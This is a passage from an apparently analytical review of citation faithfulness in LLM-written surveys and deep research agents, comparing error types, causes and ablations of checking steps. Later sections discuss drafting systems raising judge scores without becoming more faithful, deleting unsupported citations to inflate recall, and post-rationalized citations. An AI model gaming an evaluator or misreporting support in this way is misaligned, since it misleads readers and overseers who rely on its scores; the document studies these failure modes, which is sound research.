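Even a reliable score of 94 percent would be hard to interpret without knowing how people score. Most of the evidence on human authors comes from medicine, where researchers have spent decades comparing statements in journal articles with the papers they cite. They call a mismatch a quotation error, although the statement is usually a paraphrase.

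Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimated that 16.9 percent of quotations were incorrect and 8.0 percent contained a major error. They found no improvement over time. Error rates varied widely between studies, so the average is not a good estimate for any particular journal.

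People checking medical articles found an error rate of 17 percent, which is close to the 14 percent of citing sentences that language model judges rejected in the long human-written computer science surveys of 2024. The similarity may be accidental, because the fields and the kinds of checkers differ.

It is also too early to say that AutoSurvey, which lacks full support for about 6 percent of its claims, cites more accurately than people do. The medical studies relied on human checkers, and the only audit of a model judge on generated surveys suggests that a model may miss errors that people catch. The texts may also differ, because a human author is probably more likely than a program working from abstracts to cite a secondary result or a detail from a methods section.

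Zhang and colleagues collected between one and five human-written surveys on each topic to build their coverage checklists, but they published no evidence scores for those surveys. Running the same claim checks on them would show whether they score above or below 94 percent with the same judge.

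## Why do drafts contain unsupported sentences when the right papers were supplied?

Wang and colleagues checked 100 unsupported claims by hand and found that about half went further than the cited paper. The table gives one of their examples for each kind of error. Two concern in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

| Error | Share | Statement in the draft | What the cited paper contains |
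|---|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralization | 51% | In-context learning can benefit from advances in multi-task learning | Work on multi-task learning, with nothing explicit about its effect on in-context learning |
| Misalignment | 39% | A statement about the European Union's data protection regulation | A passing mention of the regulation |
| Misinterpretation | 10% | In-context learning adapts a model to new tasks from a few examples, without retraining | Work on a different kind of learning, with remarks on the limits of in-context learning |

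The boundaries between these categories are loose. The statement in the last row describes in-context learning in a standard and correct way, so the mistake is arguably the choice of paper. The statement in the first row connects two subjects that the paper never connects, which is a little different from generalizing a result from one river to all rivers.

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar analysis of STORM, which writes encyclopedia articles from web sources. A judge model rated 85 percent of STORM's sentences as supported. In the unsupported sentences from ten articles, the main problems were improper inferences and inaccurate paraphrases, and invented content was a smaller problem. One article claimed that religion had always been the most important part of life in Lahaina, a town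 in Hawaii, but its source discussed Hawaiian life in general and never mentioned Lahaina. Another gave June 2020 as the completion date of the Crimean Bridge, but its source said only that the bridge opened to freight trains that month and that a passenger train had crossed it the previous December.

Misreading therefore seems to matter more in STORM's articles than in AutoSurvey's surveys. This may be because articles about places and events contain many dates and details to get wrong, while surveys contain more general statements. But in both systems, many of the errors are inferences that the source doesn't justify. Experienced Wikipedia editors noticed this too when they compared STORM's articles with those of a simpler system. When they preferred the simpler system's article, they usually also rated STORM's as less verifiable, and Shao and colleagues traced the low ratings to speculation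 and to connections between facts that no source had made.

Researchers have proposed several causes for such errors, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Writing from memory and citing afterwards

Wang and colleagues took the large share of overgeneralizations as a sign that models still rely heavily on parametric knowledge. On this view, the model learned in training that neural networks often outperform hydrological models, wrote that down, and then cited the closest of its 60 papers, Okafor and Lind's. But it could also have written the same sentence without using that knowledge, by summarizing Okafor and Lind too loosely. A reader can't tell from the draft which happened.

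*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. It calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if, in addition, the document was among those supplied and the statement causally depends on it.

A model may write an answer it learned in training and then look for a document to cite, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany and supplies two documents, one saying that the capital is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model answers "Berlin" from training and then cites the first document, the citation is correct but not faithful, because the answer didn't come from that document. If it cites the second because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is wrong.

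The researchers tested for this with Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer from supplied documents. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin," into a different passage and asked again. The phrase alone was no good reason to cite that passage, but the model cited it in 12 percent of cases when the passage came from an unrelated document, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had already cited it for something else.

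These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have cited the same passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with this comparison added, using a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They measured the effect of the planted words as

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted})$$

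For relevant passages that the model had not cited, the second term is always zero, because removing the planted words restores the original prompt and therefore the original answer. The effect was 9 to 15 percentage points on three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, but only 3 points on a set that used other web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the cartoon instead.

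Comparing citation rates with and without the planted words mattered most for passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. Without the planted words, the model cited these passages in 100 percent of cases, because the researchers had selected them for being cited. With the words planted, it cited them somewhere in the answer in 79 to 90 percent of cases, which would look like severe post-rationalization without that baseline. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

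Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the doctored passage could also be read as following instructions. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the passages, and the doctored passage contained the words of the planted claim.

Both experiments suggest that models sometimes cite a paper because its wording matches the sentence. This could explain many of the misaligned citations in surveys, where the 60 papers share much of their vocabulary. If Marsh's introduction describes the flood result in nearly the same words as the draft, a model that matches wording may well cite Marsh.

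The experiments do not show that the sentences themselves came from memory. A model could take its answer from the article about Heath Ledger and still choose the citation by comparing words. A better test would be to change a fact in the source. If Okafor and Lind's abstract were changed to say that the error fell by a third and the draft still said a fifth, the figure must have come from somewhere else. Wallat and colleagues list this as a condition for a faithful citation but did not test it. Memory therefore remains a plausible explanation for overgeneralized claims in surveys, but there is no direct evidence for it.

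### Seeing too little of each paper

A model that sees only an abstract may have to guess at details or leave out conditions. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested how much this matters by varying the amount of text the model saw from each source. Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop, wrote short cited reports on 63 questions, each based on the title and abstract of a recent paper. It received either the works cited in that paper or papers found by a search. An entailment model then checked each cited claim against its source.

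| Characters shown per source | Claims supported, authors' own references | Claims supported, papers from search |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 37% | 45% |
| 800 | 51% | 55% |
| 1,200 | 52% | 57% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% |

Supplying the right papers did not make the claims better supported. At 400 characters, the model's claims were less well supported with the authors' references than with the search results. Chaganti suggests this may be because the model attempted harder claims. At 1,500 characters, support was no different, but coverage improved. The model cited 60 percent of the works on the authors' list when given them, compared with 40 percent when it relied on the search.

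Showing the model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400 improved support by 21 points with the authors' references and by 13 or 14 points with the search results. A second judge found gains of 23 and 17 points, respectively. The model wrote more cited claims on average at 1,500 characters in both conditions, so the improvement didn't come from making fewer claims.

The experiment hardly tests whether drafting models need full texts. A typical abstract is longer than 1,000 characters, so the largest gain, between 400 and 800 characters, came from giving the model more of the abstract. The last step, which usually goes past the abstract, added about 6 points with the authors' references and only 1 with the search results. The model always received text from the beginning of each paper, so the results also can't separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of its position.

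DeepSurvey makes a more direct comparison, in which replacing notes on full papers with abstracts lowered citation recall by three points. SurveyAgent-HKA drafts from abstracts, yet nearly 99 percent of its claims were fully supported. It is well established that a small model makes more errors when it sees only part of an abstract. Working from complete abstracts probably causes some errors too, but it doesn't look like the main cause in current systems.

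### Writing more than the evidence allows

A minimum length may push a model to write more than its papers support, but the published evidence on this is indirect. Wang and colleagues compared AutoSurvey at four survey lengths with a simpler program that also retrieved papers but just kept prompting the model to continue.

| Survey length in tokens | Simpler program, recall | Simpler program, precision | AutoSurvey, recall | Human surveys, recall |
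|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 78.1% | 71.9% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| 16,000 | 71.5% | 65.3% | 81.3% | 88.5% |
| 32,000 | 79.9% | 65.0% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| 64,000 | 68.8% | 62.0% | 82.3% | 86.3% |

The simpler program's recall dropped at 16,000 tokens, recovered fully at 32,000 and then fell to its lowest for the longest surveys. The scores varied more than twice as much at the two lengths with low averages, so a few bad surveys may account for part of the pattern. Precision declined more clearly, although most of the decline happened between the first two lengths.

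AutoSurvey's recall was steadier, perhaps because it runs separate searches, so a longer survey with more subsections also gets more evidence. This fits the idea that length reduces support only when the text outgrows the evidence. But the two programs differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish this. The comparison also concerns the length of a whole survey, which can grow without any subsection becoming longer.

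*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality (2025)* is the closest thing to a controlled test. Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies and other factual descriptions, changing only the requested length, which was around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. According to Chaganti's summary, the longer responses were less accurate, and the researchers attributed this to the model running out of reliable knowledge. A model given little evidence might run out of supported claims in the same way. However, GPT-4o had no sources in this test, so the result may not apply to a model with 60 abstracts in its prompt.

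Comparisons between short and long texts can also mislead. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality (2026)*, concise answers at first seemed more faithful to their sources than verbose ones. After a rerun with 50 answers in each condition, the paper attributed this advantage entirely to the concise answers containing fewer claims. In Chaganti's experiment, reports based on search results grew from 1,439 to 1,674 tokens as the model received more of each source, yet they became better supported.

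Minimum lengths could plausibly lead to unsupported claims in survey subsections, but no published test appears to have varied the minimum length alone. A simple test would give a model the same 60 papers each time, require at least 200, 500 or 900 words, and measure the share of supported claims. The citation requirement should stay the same throughout, because some survey prompts require both length and many citations. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking? (2026)*, an experiment on invented references, separates the two requirements. One of its prompts requires at least two academic citations, and another requires an answer of similar length without mentioning citations or sources.

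### Searching too much

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found in *Cited but Not Verified* that citations became less accurate as deep research agents searched more. They first tested 14 models on questions that required web research. The best-known commercial models nearly always linked to a working page on the right topic, but only 39 to 77 percent of their citations supported the facts they were cited for.

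They then limited the number of tool calls (uses of a tool such as web search) that two of the models could make. The table shows the share of citations whose source supported the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

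Accuracy fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92 percent of the links still worked and led to relevant pages at every depth, so the agents were not citing off-topic pages more often. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, in which a model with more sources to combine mixes up which fact came from which page.

That explanation is reasonable, but others also fit the numbers. More than half of GPT-5.4's decline happened between 2 and 10 tool calls, and ten searches don't return much material for a model of this kind. An agent that searches more may also write more specific sentences, which are harder to support.

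The scoring may also have contributed. It checks each citation separately, so if a sentence combines facts from two pages, both citations can fail even though the pages together support it. It also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Deeper research probably leads to more sentences that combine sources, which would lower the scores even if the agent made no more mistakes. Onweller and colleagues do not report the number of citations at each depth, and some of these percentages may rest on few cases. For example, 11 correct citations out of 14 would give a score of 78.6 percent.

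Chaganti found that more text improved support, but this effect and the one above could both be real because the studies added different things. Chaganti showed the model more of each source, up to 1,500 characters, while Onweller and colleagues let agents collect more sources. The models also differed greatly in size, and Chaganti's smaller model never received anything close to the output of 150 tool calls.

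Chaganti describes two studies suggesting that extra text can also hurt. In *WebCiteS* (2024), Deng and colleagues found that citations got worse when models received full web pages instead of selected snippets. Xia (2026) found that several small models made less use of evidence inside a long input than of the same evidence by itself. Xia's design is more informative here because it kept the evidence the same.

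However, having many sources does not always lead to poor support. TargetedRAG put 300 abstracts into one prompt, and about 96 percent of its claims were fully supported. Those abstracts were clean, numbered, and drawn from a prepared collection, whereas a web agent accumulates pages of varying quality over many steps. The decline with search depth was measured in only two web agents under one scoring method. It is unknown whether overload causes the decline, or whether it would occur in a program that drafts from a fixed set of papers.

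### Passing notes between agents

In many agent systems, the model that writes the final text never sees the original papers. For example, one agent reads Okafor and Lind and notes that a neural network reduced forecast error by a fifth on one river. A second agent combines this note with several others and leaves out that the result came from one river. The writing agent follows the combined note and writes that neural networks reduce forecast error by a fifth, citing Okafor and Lind, whose paper reported this for only one river.

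In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in three open-source deep research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, searcher agents condense web pages, researcher agents turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator manages the work and produces the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters.

The researchers used a judge model to compare sampled sentences from each agent with the material the agent had received. If the material did not fully support a sentence, the judge recorded a hallucination. If it did, the judge checked the citations. An agent could fail this check by relying on uncited material, by leaving out citations altogether, or by including only some of those needed.

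The researchers also traced errors in the finished reports back through the agents. The table gives both results, based on 20 research questions. It leaves out AI-Q's planning agent, to which the researchers traced no errors.

| System | Agent | Sentences or snippets with a mistake | Share of final errors assigned to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Searcher, summaries of several pages | 62.0% | 0.4% |
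| AI-Q | Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, copied snippets | 6.4% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher, summaries of one page | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Researcher | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher, summaries of one page | 14.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | 50.0% | 0% |
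| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

Hirsch and colleagues conclude that most errors in the final reports start at the orchestrator. In AI-Q, about 70 percent of the orchestrator's errors involved missing or incomplete citations, and the rest were hallucinations; in MS-Agent, nearly all concerned citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a smaller model throughout, 95 percent of the errors in the final reports were hallucinations, and the orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

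The tracing method probably overstates the orchestrator's share, however. It works backwards from the finished report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If AI-Q's researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops one of its citations, the method assigns the whole error to the orchestrator without checking the researcher. The 84.7 percent is therefore the share of errors to which the orchestrator contributed, and some of those sentences may have been wrong before they reached it.

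The judge is also imperfect: it agreed with human annotators on 38 of 50 sentences, all from AI-Q. That agreement is high enough to trust the large differences in the table but not the small ones.

Even so, the tracing shows that errors pass from one agent to the next. In AI-Q, about 15 percent of the errors in the final reports came from earlier agents, and in MS-Agent almost half came from the reporter. Hirsch and colleagues also ran AI-Q on 50 questions with the researcher's notes replaced by snippets copied from the sources. Citation recall rose from 64.5 to 69.7 percent and precision from 87.6 to 94.1 percent, which suggests that the notes had caused some of the errors. Each score has a standard error of about four points, though, so the gain in recall could be due to chance.

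The differences between agents suggest that combining sources is riskier than passing notes alone. Summaries of a single page had few mistakes, while every agent that combined material from several pages made many. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that much of the variation in the kinds of error comes from how capable the underlying models are, because AI-Q and MS-Agent use weaker models for the early steps. They did not run every agent on the same model to test this.

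Model capability can't fully explain these errors, though. In MS-Agent, the searcher runs GPT-5 nano and made mistakes in fewer than 1 percent of its summaries. The reporter runs the stronger GPT-5 mini but made mistakes in 62 percent of its sentences. The reporter had the harder job, because it had to write a chapter from many notes and keep track of where each fact came from. A model drafting a survey subsection has much the same job, even when it reads the papers directly.

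## Which checks during drafting reduce citation errors?

Most of the evidence on these checks comes from ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system and see how its scores change. In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested AutoSurvey without retrieval and, separately, without the step in which the model reviews its own citations.

| Version of AutoSurvey | Citation recall | Citation precision |
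|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.48% | 77.15% |
| Without retrieval | 60.11% | 51.65% |
| Without self-review | 83.23% | 76.36% |

### Supplying better papers

Retrieval made far more difference than self-review. Without it, recall fell by 23 points and precision by more than 25.

That test compares supplying papers with supplying none. Yang and colleagues tested a milder change in DeepSurvey, which searches by following citations from paper to paper and uses a model to filter the results. When they replaced this search with a lookup in a fixed database, precision fell from 57 to 41 percent and recall fell by slightly more. The two tests used different systems and judges, but it seems that poorly chosen papers can cause a good part of the harm that comes from supplying none.

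Some changes to the search hardly matter. Wang and colleagues also had a model rewrite the search query for their simpler program, which keeps prompting the model to continue. Precision changed by one point or less at every survey length.

The search itself costs very little, but the model then has to process the retrieved text. A 32,000-token survey took about 3 million input tokens and 113,000 output tokens. Wang and colleagues put the cost, at the prices of the time, at $0.89 with Claude 3 Haiku, $11.72 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and $33.48 with GPT-4. GPT-4 had slightly better precision than Haiku but slightly worse recall, so paying almost 40 times as much did not clearly improve the citations.

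### Self-review

In AutoSurvey's self-review, the model receives its finished subsection, the same papers and the same four rules on when to cite. The prompt instructs it to check every citation and, if a paper cannot support the sentence that cites it, to correct the title "or just remove it," without changing anything else.

Removing this step lowered recall by a quarter of a point and precision by less than one point. The published spread around these scores is four to six points, so the experiment detected no effect. The judges still found about 17 percent of the citing sentences unsupported, so many errors were left to correct.

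The ban on changing sentences is probably one reason. About half of the unsupported claims that Wang and colleagues examined by hand overstated what the cited paper found. If the draft states that neural networks forecast floods more accurately than hydrological models and cites Okafor and Lind, the right correction is to add "on one river." The model can't make that correction because it can only leave, replace or delete the citation.

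The same model writes and reviews the text using the same papers, so if it misread an abstract while drafting, it may well repeat the error in review. The prompt has it check the whole subsection in one pass and doesn't require it to find the passage that supports each sentence.

After the citation check, AutoSurvey has the model rewrite each subsection so that it connects better with its neighbours. The published prompt for this step includes the neighbouring text but none of the papers, and it forbids changes to the citations. The model can therefore change a sentence that matched its source during the check so that it no longer does, while the citation stays the same.

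The scoring may also miss some improvement. Under the judges' prompt, a claim is faithful if the source supports its "core part," so a judge might not notice a missing qualification.

Self-review did more for the simpler program. The table gives recall and then precision, in percent.

| Survey length in tokens | Simpler program | With a rewritten query | With self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 78.1 / 71.9 | 81.0 / 71.8 | 82.3 / 76.8 |
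| 16,000 | 71.5 / 65.3 | 77.7 / 66.3 | 79.7 / 73.7 |
| 32,000 | 79.9 / 65.0 | 76.6 / 65.4 | 80.5 / 72.2 |
| 64,000 | 68.8 / 62.0 | 69.8 / 62.2 | 73.1 / 68.4 |

Precision rose by five to eight points. This brought the simpler program within a point of AutoSurvey at 8,000 tokens, but at 64,000 tokens it was still nine points behind on both measures.

The simpler program probably gained more because its drafts were worse, especially towards the end. Wang and colleagues divided the surveys into fifths and found that the simpler program's recall fell from 77 percent in the first fifth to 50 percent in the last, while AutoSurvey's stayed between 79 and 85 percent. They suggest that errors accumulate when a model keeps building on its own earlier text, which AutoSurvey avoids by drafting each subsection separately.

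Part of the gain could also come from deleted citations. At 16,000 tokens, the simpler program started with about 715 supported sentences in every 1,000 that had a citation. Suppose that self-review did nothing except strip the citations from 103 of the 285 unsupported ones. These sentences would no longer count as claims, and recall would become

$$\frac{715}{1{,}000 - 103} = 79.7\%$$

This exactly matches the published score with self-review, but the 103 sentences would remain in the survey without a source. Some might be background that needs no citation, but readers could no longer check the others. Wang and colleagues do not report how many citations the model deleted and how many it corrected, so we can't tell how much of the gain is real.

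Self-review also adds to the cost, because the program resends the papers and the model rewrites the whole subsection. The 113,000 output tokens are about three and a half times the length of the finished survey, which is consistent with the model writing the text once as a draft, again after the citation check, and again after the smoothing. I would guess that the check accounts for between a third and a half of AutoSurvey's cost.

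### Assigned papers and repeated attempts

After the model writes each paragraph, DeepSurvey compares the citations with the papers it assigned to the section before drafting. If it finds an error, the model rewrites the paragraph. DeepSurvey also keeps a list of up to ten recent failures, without duplicates, and adds it to later prompts so that the model can avoid repeating them.

If the model cites the invented paper by Okafor and Petersen, AutoSurvey would replace it with the real paper that has the closest title. DeepSurvey should reject the paragraph and have the model try again, which gives the model a chance to find the right source or drop the claim.

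Once the draft is complete, a planning agent directs further revision. It can send other agents to fetch notes and source passages, review the text, or edit it. It stops when it judges the draft satisfactory or reaches a maximum number of rounds.

Yang and colleagues removed these parts in turn. The last column gives the share of citations that public paper indexes could recognize.

| Version of DeepSurvey | Recall | Precision | Valid citations |
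|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.0% | 56.9% | 99.6% |
| Without planned writing and paragraph checks | 59.3% | 50.9% | 61.0% |
| Without revision of the finished draft | 61.3% | 53.7% | 99.4% |
| With a fixed cycle of review and revision | 59.1% | 51.1% | 100% |
| Without analysis of how papers relate | 63.6% | 57.4% | 99.8% |

The clearest result is that valid citations fell to 61 percent when the experiment removed both the checks and the outline-based writing. Because it removed them together, the experiment can't show what the paragraph check achieves alone. Some of the invalid citations may refer to real papers but be badly formatted, since the measure doesn't separate these from fabricated ones. Still, the checks and outline-based writing together clearly keep nearly all citations tied to identifiable papers.

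The checks appear to have a much smaller effect on support, at four points of recall and six of precision. Without them, 39 percent of citations were invalid and precision was 50.9 percent. If the invalid citations counted as failures, 83 percent of the valid ones must have passed (50.9 divided by 61.0), compared with only 57 percent in the complete system. It seems more likely that the evaluation left out the invalid citations, or that the judge accepted some of them. If the evaluation left them out, only about 31 percent of all citations in the version without checks were both valid and useful, and the checks matter more than the precision scores suggest.

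The results for revision are less certain. A fixed cycle of review and revision scored about two points lower than no revision on both citation measures, although it raised the content score from 7.9 to 8.2 out of 10. Perhaps reviewers ask for more analysis, and the model then adds claims that its papers don't support. In line with this, removing the analysis of how papers relate slightly raised both citation scores and made the text shallower. But these citation differences are smaller than the usual variation in recall between runs of DeepSurvey, so they could be due to chance.

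*InsightRAG* also gives each section a fixed list of papers, and it had high citation recall. The published ablations remove parts of the search and the outline but not this restriction, so they don't show how much it contributed to the recall.

A restriction could go wrong if papers are put in the wrong category. In one of those ablations, only 26 percent of papers were in a suitable category before a model refined the outline, compared with 75 percent afterwards. If the program puts Okafor and Lind's paper under rainfall radar, the model writing about neural networks can't cite it, however well the paragraph check works.

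The paragraph check should add little cost when few paragraphs fail. DeepSurvey also has to read the full papers and take notes on them, but Yang and colleagues say the whole pipeline is inexpensive to rerun because its main models are open-source.

### Review by another agent

SurveyWeave assigns writing and checking to different agents. The agent responsible for the papers checks the compiled survey against the full texts of the cited papers, starting with the results that comparisons depend on. In a shared file, it records each problem's location, why it matters to a reader, a recommended fix, and whether it is major or minor. The writing agent then revises the text and notes what it did, and the reviewer accepts the fix or reopens the issue. This repeats while major issues remain, for up to three rounds.

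The process avoids several weaknesses of AutoSurvey's self-review. The writing agent can change the sentence, the reviewer can read beyond the abstract, and someone other than the writer decides whether the correction worked. In the flood survey, the reviewer could learn from Okafor and Lind's methods section that the study covered only one river, and ask for a narrower claim.

Zhang and colleagues tested three versions with fewer reviews.

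| Version of SurveyWeave | What is missing | Evidence score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Nothing | 97.8 | 88.5 |
| One-way pipeline | All reviews between agents | 91.0 | 84.0 |
| One-shot outline | Reviews and revisions by the outline agent | 90.9 | 82.5 |
| Collection-only paper agent | Reviews by the paper agent | 90.1 | 81.8 |

The one-shot outline version's evidence score was as low as the one-way pipeline's, even though its paper agent still reviewed the survey's claims for up to three rounds. Checking claims against full texts is therefore unlikely to account for the 6.8-point gap between the complete system and the one-way pipeline.

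The outline agent may matter because it can cut or narrow a section that the papers can't support. But the collection-only version kept this ability and still lost nearly eight points. The system may need both kinds of review, or the experiment may have been too small to separate their effects.

The paper does not state how many topics this experiment covered, but the scores suggest about five. Each survey's presentation score is the average of four ratings that are multiples of 25, so it must be a multiple of 6.25, as must the new-insight score. All eight published averages for these two scores are multiples of 1.25 after rounding, as they would be if each averaged five surveys. A seven-point gap is probably still larger than the error from sampling claims, but one or two difficult topics could strongly affect it.

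The combined score also doesn't show which errors the reviews prevented. A 6.8-point drop could come from factual accuracy falling by about 14 points, which would mean more unsupported claims, or from attribution completeness falling by 27, which would mostly mean missing citations. It could also come from a mixture of the two.

### What the reviews cost

SurveyWeave costs far more than the other systems that Zhang and colleagues ran. The table compares four of them and gives their evidence scores from the main test on 36 topics.

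| System | Review of the draft | Evidence score | Cost per survey | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TargetedRAG | None | 95.1 | $0.40 | 12 |
| AutoSurvey | Self-review of citations | 92.5 | $4.39 | 16 |
| SurveyAgent-HKA | A reviewer, with up to three rounds of revision | 98.3 | $7.72 | 79 |
| SurveyWeave | Review between agents, with full texts | 97.7 | $27.82 | 113 |

The cheapest system, at $0.40, has no review step but scored higher than AutoSurvey with self-review. It had the advantage of using SurveyWeave's paper collection, and its cost presumably excludes collecting those papers. SurveyAgent-HKA got the highest evidence score for just over a quarter of SurveyWeave's cost, although its surveys covered less of each field. Someone who cares only about citations therefore has little reason to pay for SurveyWeave, whose higher cost also covers better coverage, figures and organization.

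Most of the $28 goes to work other than checking claims. The helper agents that check claims during the final review cost $0.81 per survey, and those that answer questions about the literature and check facts in figures and tables cost another $2.75. Much of the rest is spent on repeated input, because each agent resends its growing conversation with every call. A survey uses about 128 million input tokens, but the provider has already processed 96 percent of them and charges less for these cached tokens.

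Adding a full-text review to a cheaper system might therefore cost only a few dollars. It would cost more than $0.81, because the paper agent also does part of the reviewing and the revisions add to the cost. This combination looks like a better use of money than AutoSurvey's self-review, but nobody seems to have tested it.

### Choosing the quotations first

All the checks so far look for errors after the model has written something. *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) reverses the order, so that the model chooses its evidence before it writes. The method has three steps:

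1. The model selects short passages from the sources.
2. It plans the sentences, deciding which passages each one will use.
3. It writes one sentence at a time, following the plan.

For the flood survey, the model might select two passages from Okafor and Lind, one reporting that the error fell by a fifth and the other that the gauges were on a single river. The plan would assign both passages to the same sentence. The model would then write that sentence from both the result and its limitation, and cite the paper the passages came from. A reader could check the sentence against two short quotations instead of searching the whole paper.

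This should reduce overreach and citations that a model adds afterwards because the wording looks similar. But the first step can still go wrong. If the model selects the result but leaves out that it came from a single river, the final sentence may be too broad, and the quotation will appear to support it. If it selects Marsh's passing mention of the result, the draft will match the quotation but cite the wrong paper.

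The paper tests the method on summarizing several documents and on answering questions at length. A survey subsection is harder in some ways, because it may draw on 60 papers and should reach conclusions that none of them states. Writing one sentence at a time also takes more calls to the model. A 500-word subsection has perhaps 25 sentences, so a survey with 28 subsections would need around 700 calls for the last step alone. Each call could be short, since the model needs only the selected passages.

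### Feedback and further searches

*OpenScholar* (2024) describes a system that answers questions about scientific literature by retrieving passages, writing a draft, and then repeatedly criticizing and revising it. According to *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that write research syntheses, the model writes up to three comments on the draft, pointing out problems such as missing content or poor organization. If a comment calls for more evidence, the system searches again. The model then revises the text using the old and new passages until it has addressed all the comments.

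The additional search is the main advantage over AutoSurvey's self-review, in which the model can only reread the same papers. If the first search missed Okafor and Lind, a comment about missing evidence on neural networks could prompt a search that finds their paper. The amount of computation depends on the number of comments. If the model handles them one at a time, it may write the answer four times before the final check.

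That final check adds citations to statements that need them and doesn't remove content, which avoids the problem of deleted citations. But because the system looks for a source after the sentence is written, it may attach a paper that merely resembles the sentence, and a sentence that no source supports stays in the draft.

Adding citations to uncited sentences can improve a draft but lower its score under AutoSurvey's rules, which count only sentences with citations. Suppose a draft has 100 factual sentences, 40 of them cited, and the citations support 36 of those. Recall is 36/40, or 90 percent. If the system then adds citations to 20 more sentences and gets 14 of them right, the number of properly supported sentences rises to 50, but recall falls to 50/60, or 83 percent. Under a rule that counts every sentence, the score would rise from 36 to 50 percent.

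### Does a check only please the judge?

A language model often checks the citations during drafting, and another usually scores the result. If both make the same mistakes, a system could learn to score higher without becoming more faithful to its sources.

Suppose a draft has 100 claims, of which 80 are supported. The judge accepts all 80 and, at the error rate found in the small human audit in *InsightRAG*, about 7 of the 20 unsupported claims, so the draft scores 87 percent. If the drafting program uses the same judge to find errors and deletes the 13 claims the judge rejects, the new draft will score 100 percent, but only 80 of its 87 claims, or 92 percent, are supported.

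In this example, the check raises true support by 12 points, so the objection is wrong if it means that such checks achieve nothing. But the perfect score is misleading, because the remaining errors are the ones the judge failed to detect. Repeated attempts could make this worse, because a model that rewrites a claim until the judge accepts it may end up with a false claim that is harder to detect.

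The published experiments don't rule out this problem. DeepSurvey's lead in recall was largest when MiMo-V2.5, the model that wrote the surveys, was also the judge. That would be expected if part of the lead came from fitting the text to the judge, but the judges also disagreed about systems with fewer checks.

SurveyWeave's agents and the judge of its claims are different OpenAI models. Its review also closely resembles the evaluation, since both compare claims with the full texts of cited papers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap between writers and judges, and also report scores from DAS-Eval, which uses a Qwen model. On DAS-Eval, SurveyWeave scored only 0.07 points higher than TargetedRAG on a five-point scale, and scored lower on 14 of 36 topics. DAS-Eval covers much more than citations and doesn't distinguish well between the best systems, so these scores don't settle whether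 the overlap favored SurveyWeave. Zhang and colleagues published no DAS-Eval scores for the versions with fewer reviews.

In AutoSurvey, Claude 3 Haiku wrote the surveys, reviewed the citations and was one of the three judges, but self-review made almost no difference to the scores. This is some evidence that sharing a model with the judge is not enough to raise them.

A direct test would have people check claims from surveys written with and without a given review step, without knowing which was which. If sources actually supported 98 percent of claims in one version and 91 percent in the other, checking about 160 claims from each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The checkers should also count factual sentences that lack a source, so that deleting a citation doesn't count as correcting it.

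## Can a model be trained to cite its sources faithfully?

Training a model can make its first drafts better supported, whereas a citation check leaves the model as it was and has to run on every new draft. With training, most of the work is done before the first survey is written, and drafting needs no extra model calls.

Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program gives each a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The model learns whatever raises the reward, even if it doesn't make the citations more faithful.

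### Learning from human raters

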